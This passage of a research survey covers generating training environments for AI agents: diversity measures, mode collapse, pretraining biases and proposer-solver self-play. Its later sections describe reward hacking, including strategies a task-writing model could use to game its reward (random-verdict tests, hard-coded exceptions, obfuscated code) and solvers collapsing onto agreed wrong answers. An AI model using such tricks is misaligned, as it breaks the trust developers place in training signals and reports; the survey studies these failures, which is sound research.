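This score doesn't measure how evenly tasks are spread across cells, since a cell counts once however many tasks fall into it. The grid is also sized to fit the most extreme tasks from all the systems compared, so a few outliers can leave the other tasks in fewer cells. Faldor and colleagues got the same ranking with finer and coarser grids, but all of those grids lie on the same two-dimensional plane.

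A projection of this kind can discard most of the variation. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the loss for metaphors written by language models. Two dimensions captured 25% to 41% of the variance, and capturing 90% took 60 to 110 dimensions. Two tasks that differ only in a discarded direction would fall in the same cell.

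ANNECS (Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved) measures progress by counting the new environments that are neither too easy nor too hard when they are created and that the system eventually solves. Despite its name, it does not test whether an environment is interestingly new, so trivial variants can raise the score. ANNECS-OMNI adds a third condition, that a language model rates the task as interesting compared with those already solved.

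Coverage of a growing archive and both progress scores can only rise or stay level, so they flatten when the diversity of new tasks collapses. A Vendi score computed on only the latest hundred tasks would fall.

### Behaviour instead of text

Tasks with similar descriptions can need different skills. "Push the box onto the plate" and "pull the box onto the plate" differ by one word, but a robot that has only learned to push will fail the second. The same robot may well succeed at "deliver the parcel to the mat", which shares hardly any words with the first task. Behavioural measures therefore compare what agents do. The most direct test is to train a policy on one task and run it unchanged on another. If the policy succeeds in the same way, the second task adds little diversity to the set.

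Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, compared agents' behaviour in 200 visual environments drawn from earlier collections. They recorded 40 attempts in each environment, half by a small model and half by a stronger one. GPT-5 split the attempts into steps such as "identifying the target position" and merged equivalent steps, which left 72 core abilities. Each environment then had a profile of the abilities it requires and their usual order. Environments with similar profiles count as redundant even if they look different.

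These profiles depend on GPT-5's labels and on the agents that made the attempts. If two tasks have the same flaw in their checkers and the agents exploit it, the tasks will look alike even if their intended solutions have nothing in common.

### Wording and strategy in mathematics

The measured evidence that differences in wording don't always match differences in strategy comes from solutions to mathematics problems, not from environments. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to the same problem used the same approach. Two annotators judged each of 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them. The researchers compared these judgements with two text measures, one based on shared word sequences and one on embeddings. Both measures sometimes gave a larger difference for two solutions that used the same approach than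 for two that used different approaches.

Text similarity can be a poor guide to whether two solutions take the same approach. Correct solutions to a problem share much of their text whatever their approach, with a median word overlap of 61%. After small rewordings, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, solutions with the same approach were further apart than solutions with different approaches. Environments also share a lot of code, such as the code that loads a simulator, so measuring their diversity this way may lead to similar errors.

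Training a model to increase a text measure of diversity can widen the gap between diversity of text and diversity of approach. Lee and colleagues studied DIVER, a method that rewards a model for varied solutions. In one version, 81% of the gain in text diversity during training came from greater variation among solutions with the same approach. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.52, compared with 1.79 after training without a diversity reward.

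A language model can judge approaches better than a text measure can. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs. But when Lee and colleagues used a Qwen model's judgements as the reward, the trained model learned to score well with that judge. The Qwen judge counted 18% fewer approaches after training, while GPT-5.2, which was not used in the training, counted 38% fewer.

OMNI-EPIC does not train its generator on the interestingness judgements, so the generator is under less pressure of this kind. The filter can still miss repetition because the judge may share the generator's blind spots, as in audits of checkers.

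### Repetition within and across models

Mode collapse is when a generator keeps producing a few kinds of output and stops producing others. Researchers can detect it by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each prompt from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. If models also converge like this when they write tasks, adding a second model to a pipeline may bring few new tasks.

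It is hard to say how alarming a similarity of 0.8 is. Jiang and colleagues report that responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offer this only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this baseline.

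Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each metaphor compared time to, which avoids using embeddings. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human responses, so it is unknown how often people would repeat the same metaphor.

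The Python exercises in Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, are closer to training environments. Each has a description, a set of tests and a reference solution, although the exercises are for students. The researchers asked a large Qwen model for 50 exercises on each of 20 combinations of theme and programming concept, such as cooking and loops. After they excluded unusable exercises, the Vendi score was about 8. Telling the model to think step by step made no difference. Three experts sorted samples of the exercises written with that instruction and found about nine different ones in 50, and the number was levelling off by that point.

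Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC, which uses an archive, for a longer period of 200 iterations without training agents. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but later tasks included moving platforms, levers and balls to kick. The run also produced groups of near variants, including one in which the robot always had to fetch something and bring it back, while the setting, the number of objects and the time limit changed. Faldor and colleagues suggest that such variations could make agents more robust. The run could not test this because it trained no agents, and 200 iterations give little idea of how varied a set of many thousands of tasks would be.

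### Remedies and their measured effects

Many pipelines filter their output or set quotas. Agent World Model, for example, removed near-duplicates and limited the number of scenarios in overrepresented categories. The paper, by Wang and colleagues, does not measure how much each step contributed. Other pipelines in the survey by Li and colleagues track which tool categories and combinations they have covered. Filters discard repeats only after the generator has written them, so more compute is wasted as the generator begins to repeat itself.

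An archive can steer the generator away from a repeat before it writes one. Removing either the archive or the interestingness judgements reduced OMNI-EPIC's coverage, so the archive alone was not enough to maintain it.

Nguyen and colleagues had the model first brainstorm unusual situations that fit the theme, without considering the programming concept, and then turn one of them into an exercise. This raised the Vendi score for 50 exercises from about 8 to 12. The experts found about 16 different exercises instead of 9, and the number was still rising. They also rated the new exercises at least as valid and relevant as the old ones, though each expert tried only six exercises in full.

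Rewording the prompt has a less certain effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the effective number of dimensions in the embeddings rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

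Random seeds do not always help either. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested models by asking them to name a shade of blue 100 times. The original Qwen3-8B model named 18 different shades, and it named 16 with a method that adds random strings to the process. The paper proposes retraining the model instead. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and each answer earns a reward for its distance from the nearest other answer. Using the nearest answer prevents one outlier from raising the reward for every answer. An answer earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers, and the training penalizes excess length and switching languages. The retrained model named 40 shades. The paper also reports large gains in embedding distance, but the training rewarded that directly, so the count of shades is more independent evidence.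 However, the count covers a single prompt, and naming colours is much simpler than writing environments.

Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods, divides the possible outputs into cells and keeps the best output found for each one. New kinds of task then compete only with tasks in their own cell, so a popular kind cannot displace them. The user must choose the features that define the cells, and a poor choice will fill them with trivial variants. OMNI-EPIC uses a grid of cells to measure the diversity of its tasks but not to select them, so its results do not show how much quality-diversity search would add.

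### Diversity scores and trained agents

Su and colleagues leave open whether differences in diversity scores meaningfully affect trained models. Zhu and colleagues come closer to an answer by using their ability profiles to choose training environments. With computation held fixed, training on more types of environment did not reliably improve the agent and sometimes made it worse. They then selected environments that together covered all 72 abilities with little redundancy. They also avoided conflicting pairs, in which the two environments would push the model's parameters in opposite directions during training.

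The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters on environments outside the training set. Single-turn scores are success rates, and multi-turn scores are normalised returns.

| Training environments | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 at random, spread over human-defined categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 34 chosen for coverage and low redundancy | 18.5 | 6.8 |
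| 30 chosen for coverage, low redundancy and low conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 |

The full selection did best and also beat the random set with a larger model. But a selection based only on coverage and low redundancy, the parts that measure diversity, did about as well as the random set. Most of the benefit therefore depended on leaving out environments that interfered with one another. A diversity score doesn't measure this interference, and very different environments may interfere more.

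Eurekaverse's Diversity Only version also did worse than the system that adapted its courses to the robot. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) looked at properties of individual environments instead, and found that agents kept more of their ability in other domains after training in environments that gave them a lot of information and required long plans. Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents well even for realistic domains such as SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, though embeddings of the two domains' task descriptions would probably be far apart.

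## Studies of how pretraining shapes the tasks that get proposed

Diversity scores compare generated tasks with one another, so they do not show which kinds of tasks the generator never proposes. Finding those gaps requires some idea of what influences the tasks a language model proposes.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote. When someone asks it for a robot task, it produces the sort of text that usually follows such a request, so how often people write about an activity affects how often the model proposes it. What the agent needs to practise affects the proposals only if the prompt contains information about the agent. A wheeled robot may need hours of practice at freeing a stuck wheel, but people write far more about delivering parcels and scoring goals.

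If a kind of task makes up 0.1% of a model's proposals, a set of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, can make rare kinds rarer. Sampling at temperature T raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a single choice decides between a common task at 90% and a rare one at 10% when T = 1, the rare one's share falls to about 1% at T = 0.5 and to zero at T = 0.

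Familiar formats and round numbers are also easy to find in generated tasks. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 two-player games. In one, players start with 10 hit points and cast spells that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. The suggested setup for another gives each player the numbers from 1 to 10. Human designers like round numbers too, and the researchers did not compare o1's games with human-designed ones on this point, so it is unclear whether models overuse them.

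### Four sources of bias

| Source | Example | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Football appears more often than freeing a stuck wheel | Same prompt, models pretrained on different text |
| Preference training | Tasks sound appealing to a reader | Same prompt, one model before and after this training |
| Example in the prompt | A sample bridge leads to more bridges | Same model, different examples |
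| Objects in the simulator | There is no cloth, so no task involves folding | Same model, different objects |

In preference training, developers train a pretrained model further to give answers that people rate highly. Raters usually judge individual answers, so this training may favour a safe, appealing task and gives no reward for proposing many kinds of task. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which training after pretraining made models' outputs more alike and less novel. However, *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, substantially increased novelty after accounting for changes in style. Novelty there means distance from the pretraining text, so a model could become more novel while still giving nearly the same answer every time. This evidence comes from general text generation,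 not from writing environments.

Models that write environments can copy details from the examples in their prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, trained such a model, and an environment it wrote early in training kept the default class name from the template. Examples can also bring familiar benchmarks into the training tasks. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTGEN*, criticise an earlier system, AgentTuning, for using a test set as its starting examples, which risks leaking test data into training.

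The simulator limits what a task can involve. OMNI-EPIC's robot cannot grasp anything, so it can deliver objects only by pushing them. In *WorkGenesis* (2026), which generates office tasks, a mechanical engineer's review of machine guards became the task of making a spreadsheet from 12 files, with no machine to inspect. Models make other mistakes when they have not explored the environment. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) found that a model given only an app's description often invented details, and that its tasks covered fewer of the app's functions than tasks written after an agent had explored the app.

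Some models also repeat themselves more than others. *CriticaLLM* (2026) collected 200 story plots from each of several models, keeping the theme and main characters the same. Gemma 2 repeated itself much less than Mistral Small and Llama 3.3. The models' villains varied more than their plots, so a new villain can make a repeated plot harder to notice. The comparison does not show which stage of training caused the differences between models.

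### People and GPT-4o with the same objects

*Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a model's proposals with those of people. The researchers gave 176 adults a list of objects in a room and asked each for at least three ways to pass the time with them, including a goal and a scoring system. GPT-4o did the same exercise, once with the instructions alone and once with each participant's values and thinking style in the prompt.

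| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 575 | 568 | 575 |
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |

When GPT-4o was given profiles, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic, and tasks with everyday objects such as hangers and treadmills almost disappeared. When the room contained another person, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, and GPT-4o proposed far fewer of these. People and the model worked from the same lists of objects, so the available objects cannot explain the differences.

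A separate group of 75 people rated GPT-4o's tasks as more fun and more novel than the human ones. The comparison may have favoured GPT-4o because it used every human task but only the first GPT-4o task for each profile. Even so, a filter that scored each task for fun and novelty would have ranked GPT-4o's tasks higher and would not have detected the shortage of household tasks.

The study concerns pastimes rather than training environments, and it tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It cannot separate the effects of pretraining and preference training because GPT-4o had undergone both.

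### Filters that favour some kinds of task

Filtering can change the balance of a task set after the model has written it. Verma and colleagues discarded games that had faulty code, did not end or allowed too many possible moves, a common problem with word games. They also required one trained agent to beat another in over 80% of matches, to show that a player could win by skill. Of the 1,000 games, 126 remained.

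Number games made up 20.3% of the games o1 proposed and 36.7% of the final set, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. About 23% of the number games made it into the final set, compared with 4% of the combat games. Verma and colleagues suggest that number games are easiest to implement and that the conditions for winning a fight are harder to describe and code. The final set therefore understates how often o1 proposed combat games.

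### AgentGen's inspiration corpus

According to Hu and colleagues, language models struggle to produce varied environments when asked for them directly. Their system, AgentGen, therefore gives GPT-4 a passage from an "inspiration corpus" before it writes each environment. They used LIMA, a varied collection of requests and answers for instruction tuning. In their example, a question about adding peanut butter powder to one's diet led to an environment in which a nutritionist writes a recipe book. GPT-4 describes the environment in English and then writes it in a planning language that specifies the conditions and effects of each action.

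AgentGen produced 592 environments with 20 tasks each. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 7,246 solutions from a planning program, mixed with general instruction data. The model's average progress towards the goal rose from 3.0% to 33.3% on four tests written in the same planning language as the environments, and from 17.6% to 30.7% on three other tests.

These gains do not show how much the corpus contributed, because Hu and colleagues report no ablation that removes it. They also ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, where the same prompt gives almost the same answer every time, so direct prompting would look repetitive whatever the model had learned in pretraining. To check diversity, they measured the similarity among 100 environment descriptions and found an average of only 0.176, but their measure compared words. Descriptions of recipes and car tyres share few words even if the tasks have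 the same structure.

A new passage can change the topic but leave the task simple or even faulty. In the recipe environment, drafting a recipe uses up the computer's charge, and no action restores it. Finalising the recipe requires a charged computer, so an agent that drafts a recipe can never finalise it. The sample task avoids this fault by starting with a finished draft, and the agent can achieve the goal with a single action, testing the recipe.

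SPADE provides the missing ablation, a comparison with and without a corpus, for a different system. Liu and colleagues trained one model both to write environments and to solve them, and gave it passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents. By their Vendi score, about 68 of every 100 environments were effectively distinct with the corpus, compared with 4 without it. At one point the model without the corpus wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

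| Version of SPADE | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 58.3 |
| No corpus | 53.5 |
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Corpus, but no training in writing environments and no memory of earlier ones | 40.5 |

About four fifths of the difference between the top two rows came from procedural puzzles, so the documents' coverage of the benchmarks' subjects, which include mathematics and science exams, probably doesn't explain most of the benefit.

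The collapse without the corpus may have come from training the model to write environments, not from pretraining. A run with neither the corpus nor this training would help separate the two causes, but Liu and colleagues do not report one. The environments from the version in the last row were as diverse as the full system's, yet training on them made the model worse, so diversity alone is not enough to improve the model.

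### Whether OMNI-EPIC copied its environments

Faldor and colleagues say they cannot rule out that OMNI-EPIC creates environments similar to those in its language model's training data. They argue that such environments would still be useful, and they believe the environments are new because they could not find the same ones online. They also suggest that a growing archive could lead the model well beyond human data, but leave this for future research.

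It is reasonable to argue that copied tasks are useful, since a robot can learn from a copied obstacle course. But if the copy resembles a test that the agent later takes, the score will make the agent seem better at new tasks than it is.

The online search is weak evidence of originality, because even a model that only recombined familiar parts would usually produce tasks with no exact match online. Ten settings, ten objects, ten obstacles and ten goals give 10,000 combinations, most of which nobody has published.

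A search can also miss familiar rules under a new name. In Isolation, one of o1's games, players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13 and may not claim a square next to one already taken. A player wins by leaving the opponent without a move. This is a version of Dawson's Chess, a puzzle from the 1930s. Verma and colleagues ran a plagiarism detector on the games' code, but it compared the games only with one another.

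Researchers have stricter ways to look for copies. *Level Generation Through Large Language Models* (2023) compared generated game levels with every level in a known training set by counting the edits needed to turn one into another, though it notes that this ignores differences in how levels play. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts looked for close matches between the methods in machine-written research proposals and those in earlier papers, and found the proposals less original than previous work had suggested. Experts could check generated environments in a similar way, by looking for matching rules in an open model's public training data. Mixing in known copies would show how often the experts miss them.

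### The argument over borrowed human taste

OMNI-EPIC follows *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) in using a language model to identify tasks that people would find interesting. Defenders of this approach say it guards against trivial variations.

An older experiment supports their concern about variety for its own sake. *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (2021) trained agents to act and speak in generated worlds with quests. More random generation made the worlds more diverse but less coherent, and the agents did worse. In one set of runs, the score for achieving all goals was 0.017 after training on fully random worlds, 0.103 without a curriculum and 0.155 with the standard generator. This is evidence that coherence helps, but a coherent task may still hold little human interest, as with freeing a stuck wheel, which few people would choose to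 write about.

Lu and colleagues argue that models trained on text lack the bodily experience that shapes human goals. People rarely write down how they shift their grip when a box starts to slip, for example, but a robot may need to learn this. Liu and colleagues add that a generator given only its own output has no source of novelty outside its weights.

A corpus widens the choice but is still limited to what people have written. SPADE also depends on its designers' list of six skills, such as logical deduction and spatial reasoning. When they cut the list to two, the average benchmark score fell from 58.3 to 53.7. Gaps in a human list can therefore lower performance, though this experiment removed skills that people had already thought of.

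Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. Their task sets, based on the game Crafter, included repetitive tasks and, in some versions, synonymous ones. Such a comparison can show whether a language model's learned sense of what is interesting helps an agent avoid repetition, but not how much the agent loses by missing tasks that nobody thought to list.

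### Omissions shared by generator and judge

A judge that accepts or rejects proposed tasks can remove tasks from the set but not add any. If the generator never proposes freeing a stuck wheel, that task won't be in the set. Asking the judge what is missing may not help if both models come from the same family, because they probably learned from much the same text. Nguyen and colleagues used a Gemini model to judge exercises written by a Qwen model, so that the judge would not favour its own family's work. This makes the verdict on each exercise more trustworthy, but the judge still assessed only the exercises that the Qwen model had written.

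A second, independent list of tasks can reveal omissions. It can even give an estimate of how many kinds both lists missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the lists contain a and b kinds of task, with m kinds in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / m.

Suppose a model proposes 50 kinds of task and people propose 60, with 40 in common. The estimated total is 75, five more than the 70 on the two lists together. If two runs of the same model each produce 50 kinds, with 48 in common, the estimated total is 52, the same as the number already found, so nothing seems to be missing. But the formula assumes that the lists are independent, and two runs of one model miss the same kinds of task.

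For office work, a list of tasks could come from records of real jobs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares agent benchmarks with O*NET, a database of occupations, using categories based only on human work. Researchers could sort generated tasks into the same categories and look for empty ones. *WorkGenesis* reports that its 20,000 tasks are spread evenly over 65 occupations. Real employment is not evenly spread, however, and readers cannot tell from the count which parts of each job are missing.

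Logs of failures by physical robots might include difficulties that job records will not, such as a robot's trouble with a slipping box. To find out whether an omission matters, researchers could train one agent on tasks of the missing kind and another on the same number of extra ordinary tasks, then test both on real cases.

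## Theory and experiments on task writers that exploit their own reward

Most of the generators described so far are prompted models whose weights stay fixed. In proposer-solver training, also called self-play, the task writer is trained too. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and reinforcement learning updates both, often as two roles of a single model. The proposer's reward should reflect how much the solver can learn from a task, but measuring that takes a lot of compute, so most systems calculate the reward from the solve rate. A proposer can then earn a high reward by writing tasks that have a suitable solve rate but don't help the solver learn.

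### The usual reward and its expected value

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, set the pattern that later systems copied. Their proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The solver sees part of this and must work out the rest: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

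r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

Harder tasks earn more, except that a task nobody solves earns nothing.

The measured share s varies by luck, so the proposer's average reward depends on the solver's true chance of success, p. Suppose the solver makes eight independent attempts. If the reward were always 1 − s, its expected value would be 1 − p. The rule for s = 1 changes nothing, since 1 − s is already 0 there. The rule for s = 0 removes a reward of 1 that would otherwise occur with probability (1 − p)⁸. The expected reward is therefore

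E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

Its slope is −1 + 8(1 − p)⁷, which is zero when 1 − p = 8^(−1/7) ≈ 0.743. The reward peaks at p ≈ 0.26, where its expected value is 0.650. Learnability, p(1 − p), peaks at 0.5 instead:

| True chance of success | Expected proposer reward | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
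| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

More attempts move the peak towards harder tasks, because they are more likely to include a rare success. The peak is at a success rate of about 17% with 16 attempts and about 6% with 64.

### A task with nothing to learn

Suppose the proposer writes a task in which the solver must guess a hidden number from 1 to 4, and the checker draws a new number for every attempt. Every guess has a 25% chance of being right, so the proposer's expected reward is 0.75 − 0.75⁸ = 0.6499, just below the maximum of 0.6501. The solver's expected reward is the same whatever it answers, so its training updates average out to zero.

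The proposer's reward for an ordinary task falls as the solver improves, from 0.65 when the solver has a 25% chance of success to 0.10 when it has a 90% chance. The reward for the guessing task never falls, so training will favour such tasks over useful ones if the proposer ever starts to write them.

The formula has this flaw because it treats every failure as room for improvement. Regret, the quantity that PAIRED estimates, would be zero here, since the best possible policy also succeeds 25% of the time. But nobody knows the best possible success rate for a newly written task.

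The noisy television problem is an older version of this problem from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning. Some curious agents earn reward for reaching situations that they predict badly, on the theory that surprise indicates something to learn. If such an agent finds a television that shows random static, it can stay there indefinitely, because the next frame never becomes predictable. One remedy is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. For a proposer, the equivalent is to reward the solver's improvement after training on a task, which takes far more computation than counting successes. Unlike the curious agent, a proposer can also write the source of noise itself.

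Absolute Zero partly guards against guessing tasks by running each proposed program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. A program that returns a random whole number from 1 to 4 would pass this check a quarter of the time. But a rejected proposal scores −1, so the program's average reward would be only about 0.25 × 0.65 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.59. Zhao and colleagues added the check to keep verification simple, and they hope to allow random programs in future versions, which would remove this protection.

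The check cannot catch a program that is predictable in principle but not in practice. For example, a program could scramble its input through a long series of multiplications and return the remainder after division by 4. It always gives the same output for the same input, but a solver that cannot follow the arithmetic still has to guess.

### Strategies that theory predicts

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analysed what an ideal proposer would do. In their system, one model with 32 billion parameters plants bugs in real code repositories as the proposer and repairs them as the solver. The proposer submits each bug with a script that runs the tests, a program that reads the results, and a patch that weakens the tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the reverse of that patch as its specification.

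The proposer's reward is −1 if the submitted bug fails a set of consistency checks, −0.8 if all or none of the solver's attempts succeed, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. For bugs that pass the checks, this is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so it peaks at the same solve rate. Wei and colleagues put that solve rate at around 0.2.

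In chess or Go, both players keep improving because each can win only by playing better. The proposer has easier options. If it can fix the solve rate at its own preferred value, it earns the maximum whatever the solver does. Wei and colleagues describe several ways to do this, each of which gets round a possible defence:

- If the proposer can write tests, it writes one that passes at random with the desired probability.
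- If tests must be deterministic, it uses the text of the solver's code to generate the "random" number. The same code always gets the same verdict, but different attempts get different ones.
- If the original code must pass, it adds an exception for exactly that code.
- If it cannot change the tests, it makes the program itself fail at random and obscures the whole codebase so that the solver cannot find the fault.

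A proposer with less freedom can still resort to "tunnel vision", controlling difficulty through a single setting. It could set multiplication problems and lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improves, or combine many moderately easy tasks into one that the solver passes only by completing them all. A solver that completes each part 90% of the time will complete a chain of 13 about a quarter of the time. If it improves to 99%, a chain of about 135 brings the rate back to a quarter. The solver learns something at first, but only about one narrow kind of task.

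They propose three remedies. The proposer should work from large and varied collections of real code or documents. Training should keep its behaviour close to what its instructions describe, so that it never reaches these strategies. Developers should not use self-play to improve a model's natural language unless human language continues to guide it, because two copies of a model can communicate well in ways that people would not understand.

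### How well the assumptions hold

Wei and colleagues derived these strategies from the rules of the game, not from their proposer's behavior. One assumption of the argument is that the proposer has enough control over the verdict. Their own system restores the original test files before it judges a repair, so the proposer can't use a test with a random result. But the proposer also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, so in principle it could make either of them produce a random verdict. It would still have to pass the consistency checks, which require tests to pass on the original code and fail after the bug is added.

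The argument also depends on training finding the best strategy, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent proposer might not design such a strategy if it is unaware of its situation.

The evidence is against a third assumption, that the solve rate strongly influences the proposer. When Wei and colleagues replaced their reward with one that depended only on the consistency checks, the trained model did almost as well. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard. The shape of the reward supports this explanation. Valid bugs can score as low as −0.8, but the expected reward stays between 0.24 and its maximum of 0.37 for any true solve rate from 15% to 40%. A solve rate measured from eight attempts is also typically off by about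 15 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues also found that training the proposer had a small effect. Their full system averaged 46.8% across coding and mathematics, compared with 45.4% when they trained only the solver. Removing earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8%. *CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward, repeats the comparison with a coding model. Compared with an untrained proposer role, the usual reward raised coding accuracy from 55.0% to 56.9% but barely changed mathematics accuracy, which went from 48.0% to 47.7%. The proposer and solver share weights in these systems, so training the solver also changes the proposer, even when the proposer has no reward of its own.

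A weak reward does little to train a proposer to exploit it, which may explain why these systems improved despite the flaw. Wei and colleagues' model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and outperformed a version trained on human-written problem reports and tests throughout training. A reward with more influence on the tasks could also do more damage.

Some evidence supports the first remedy. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the proposer settled into trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code, or to undo real changes from the repository's history, produced better training. It is not clear that the reward caused the collapse into one-line changes, since such bugs are easy to solve and so earn little reward. SPADE's repeated mazes, which appeared when its model had no documents to draw on, are a similar case.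 *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies the same remedy to reasoning problems by putting human-written examples in the proposer's prompt.

### Filtering tasks and grounding rewards

If a task's answer depends on chance, a developer can try to keep the task out of training or to make the rewards more accurate. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Survive or Collapse* by training Qwen3-4B to write Python programs and predict their output. A filter let a program into the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. When the filter was off, any readable proposal entered.

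They also varied the rewards. A grounded solver reward compares the answer with the program's real output. A self-consistency reward measures only how many of the solver's 16 answers to the same question agree. The proposer earns more when the solver fails, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. To rule out effects specific to Python, they repeated the experiment in a small arithmetic language whose expressions always give a single integer. The table shows accuracy on separate problems.

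| Filter | Proposer reward uses | Solver reward uses | Python | Arithmetic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
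| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards. Without the filter, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, side effects and the like. These are natural versions of the guessing task, and the solver could not learn from them even when its reward used the real output. In the arithmetic language, where such programs cannot exist, a grounded reward alone prevented collapse. The conclusion that no reward works without a filter therefore applies to environments where outputs can be ambiguous.

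The ambiguous programs fit the prediction that a proposer will exploit chance, since it earns more when the solver fails. However, no run used an untrained proposer without the filter, so some of these programs may have appeared only because nothing kept them out. The collapse with the agreement reward has a different cause. The solver can earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times, and within about 200 steps its reward exceeded its real accuracy by almost 100 percentage points.

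Pu and colleagues also report that giving the proposer access to real outputs sped up this collapse. They suggest that the proposer's cleaner tasks made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. But in the arithmetic language, final accuracy was higher with this proposer (38%) than with one that used its own claimed outputs (18%), so the effect may not be general.

A filter can work without being perfect. Pu and colleagues let a share of the rejected programs through and trained with the agreement reward. Accuracy was 67% with no leak and 65% with a 20% leak, but only 0.4% with a 40% leak. Rewards had already begun to diverge from real accuracy at a 5% leak. In another run, they kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through, and accuracy fell to 42% by step 450, although the same leak from the start had done almost no harm. This difference may come from variation between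 runs, which would also make the exact leak rate at which accuracy collapses uncertain.

Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals passed the strict filter and entered the pool. The solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it practised on stored tasks, and stopped improving after about 440. The filter also does not prevent tunnel vision, since a long multiplication gives the same result every time.

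### Narrowing under a learned predictor

Running the solver on every proposed task is slow, especially in software repair, where one attempt can take tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced the solver with a small classifier while training the generator. They first had the solver attempt each task in a generated set eight times, and labelled a task useful if the solver succeeded one, two or three times. They then trained the classifier to predict these labels from the internal activations of a frozen language model as it processed the task. The generator received the classifier's score as its reward, or a penalty if the task was invalid.

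The classifier was far from accurate. For programming puzzles in the style of Absolute Zero, its balanced accuracy was 65%, where guessing gives 50%. A generator trained on such a score might learn to please the classifier without writing more useful tasks. Wolf and colleagues tested this by running the real solver on new tasks after training:

| Generator (solver with 3 billion parameters) | Useful tasks | Valid tasks | Tasks on the most common topic |
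|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 66.5% | 31.8% |
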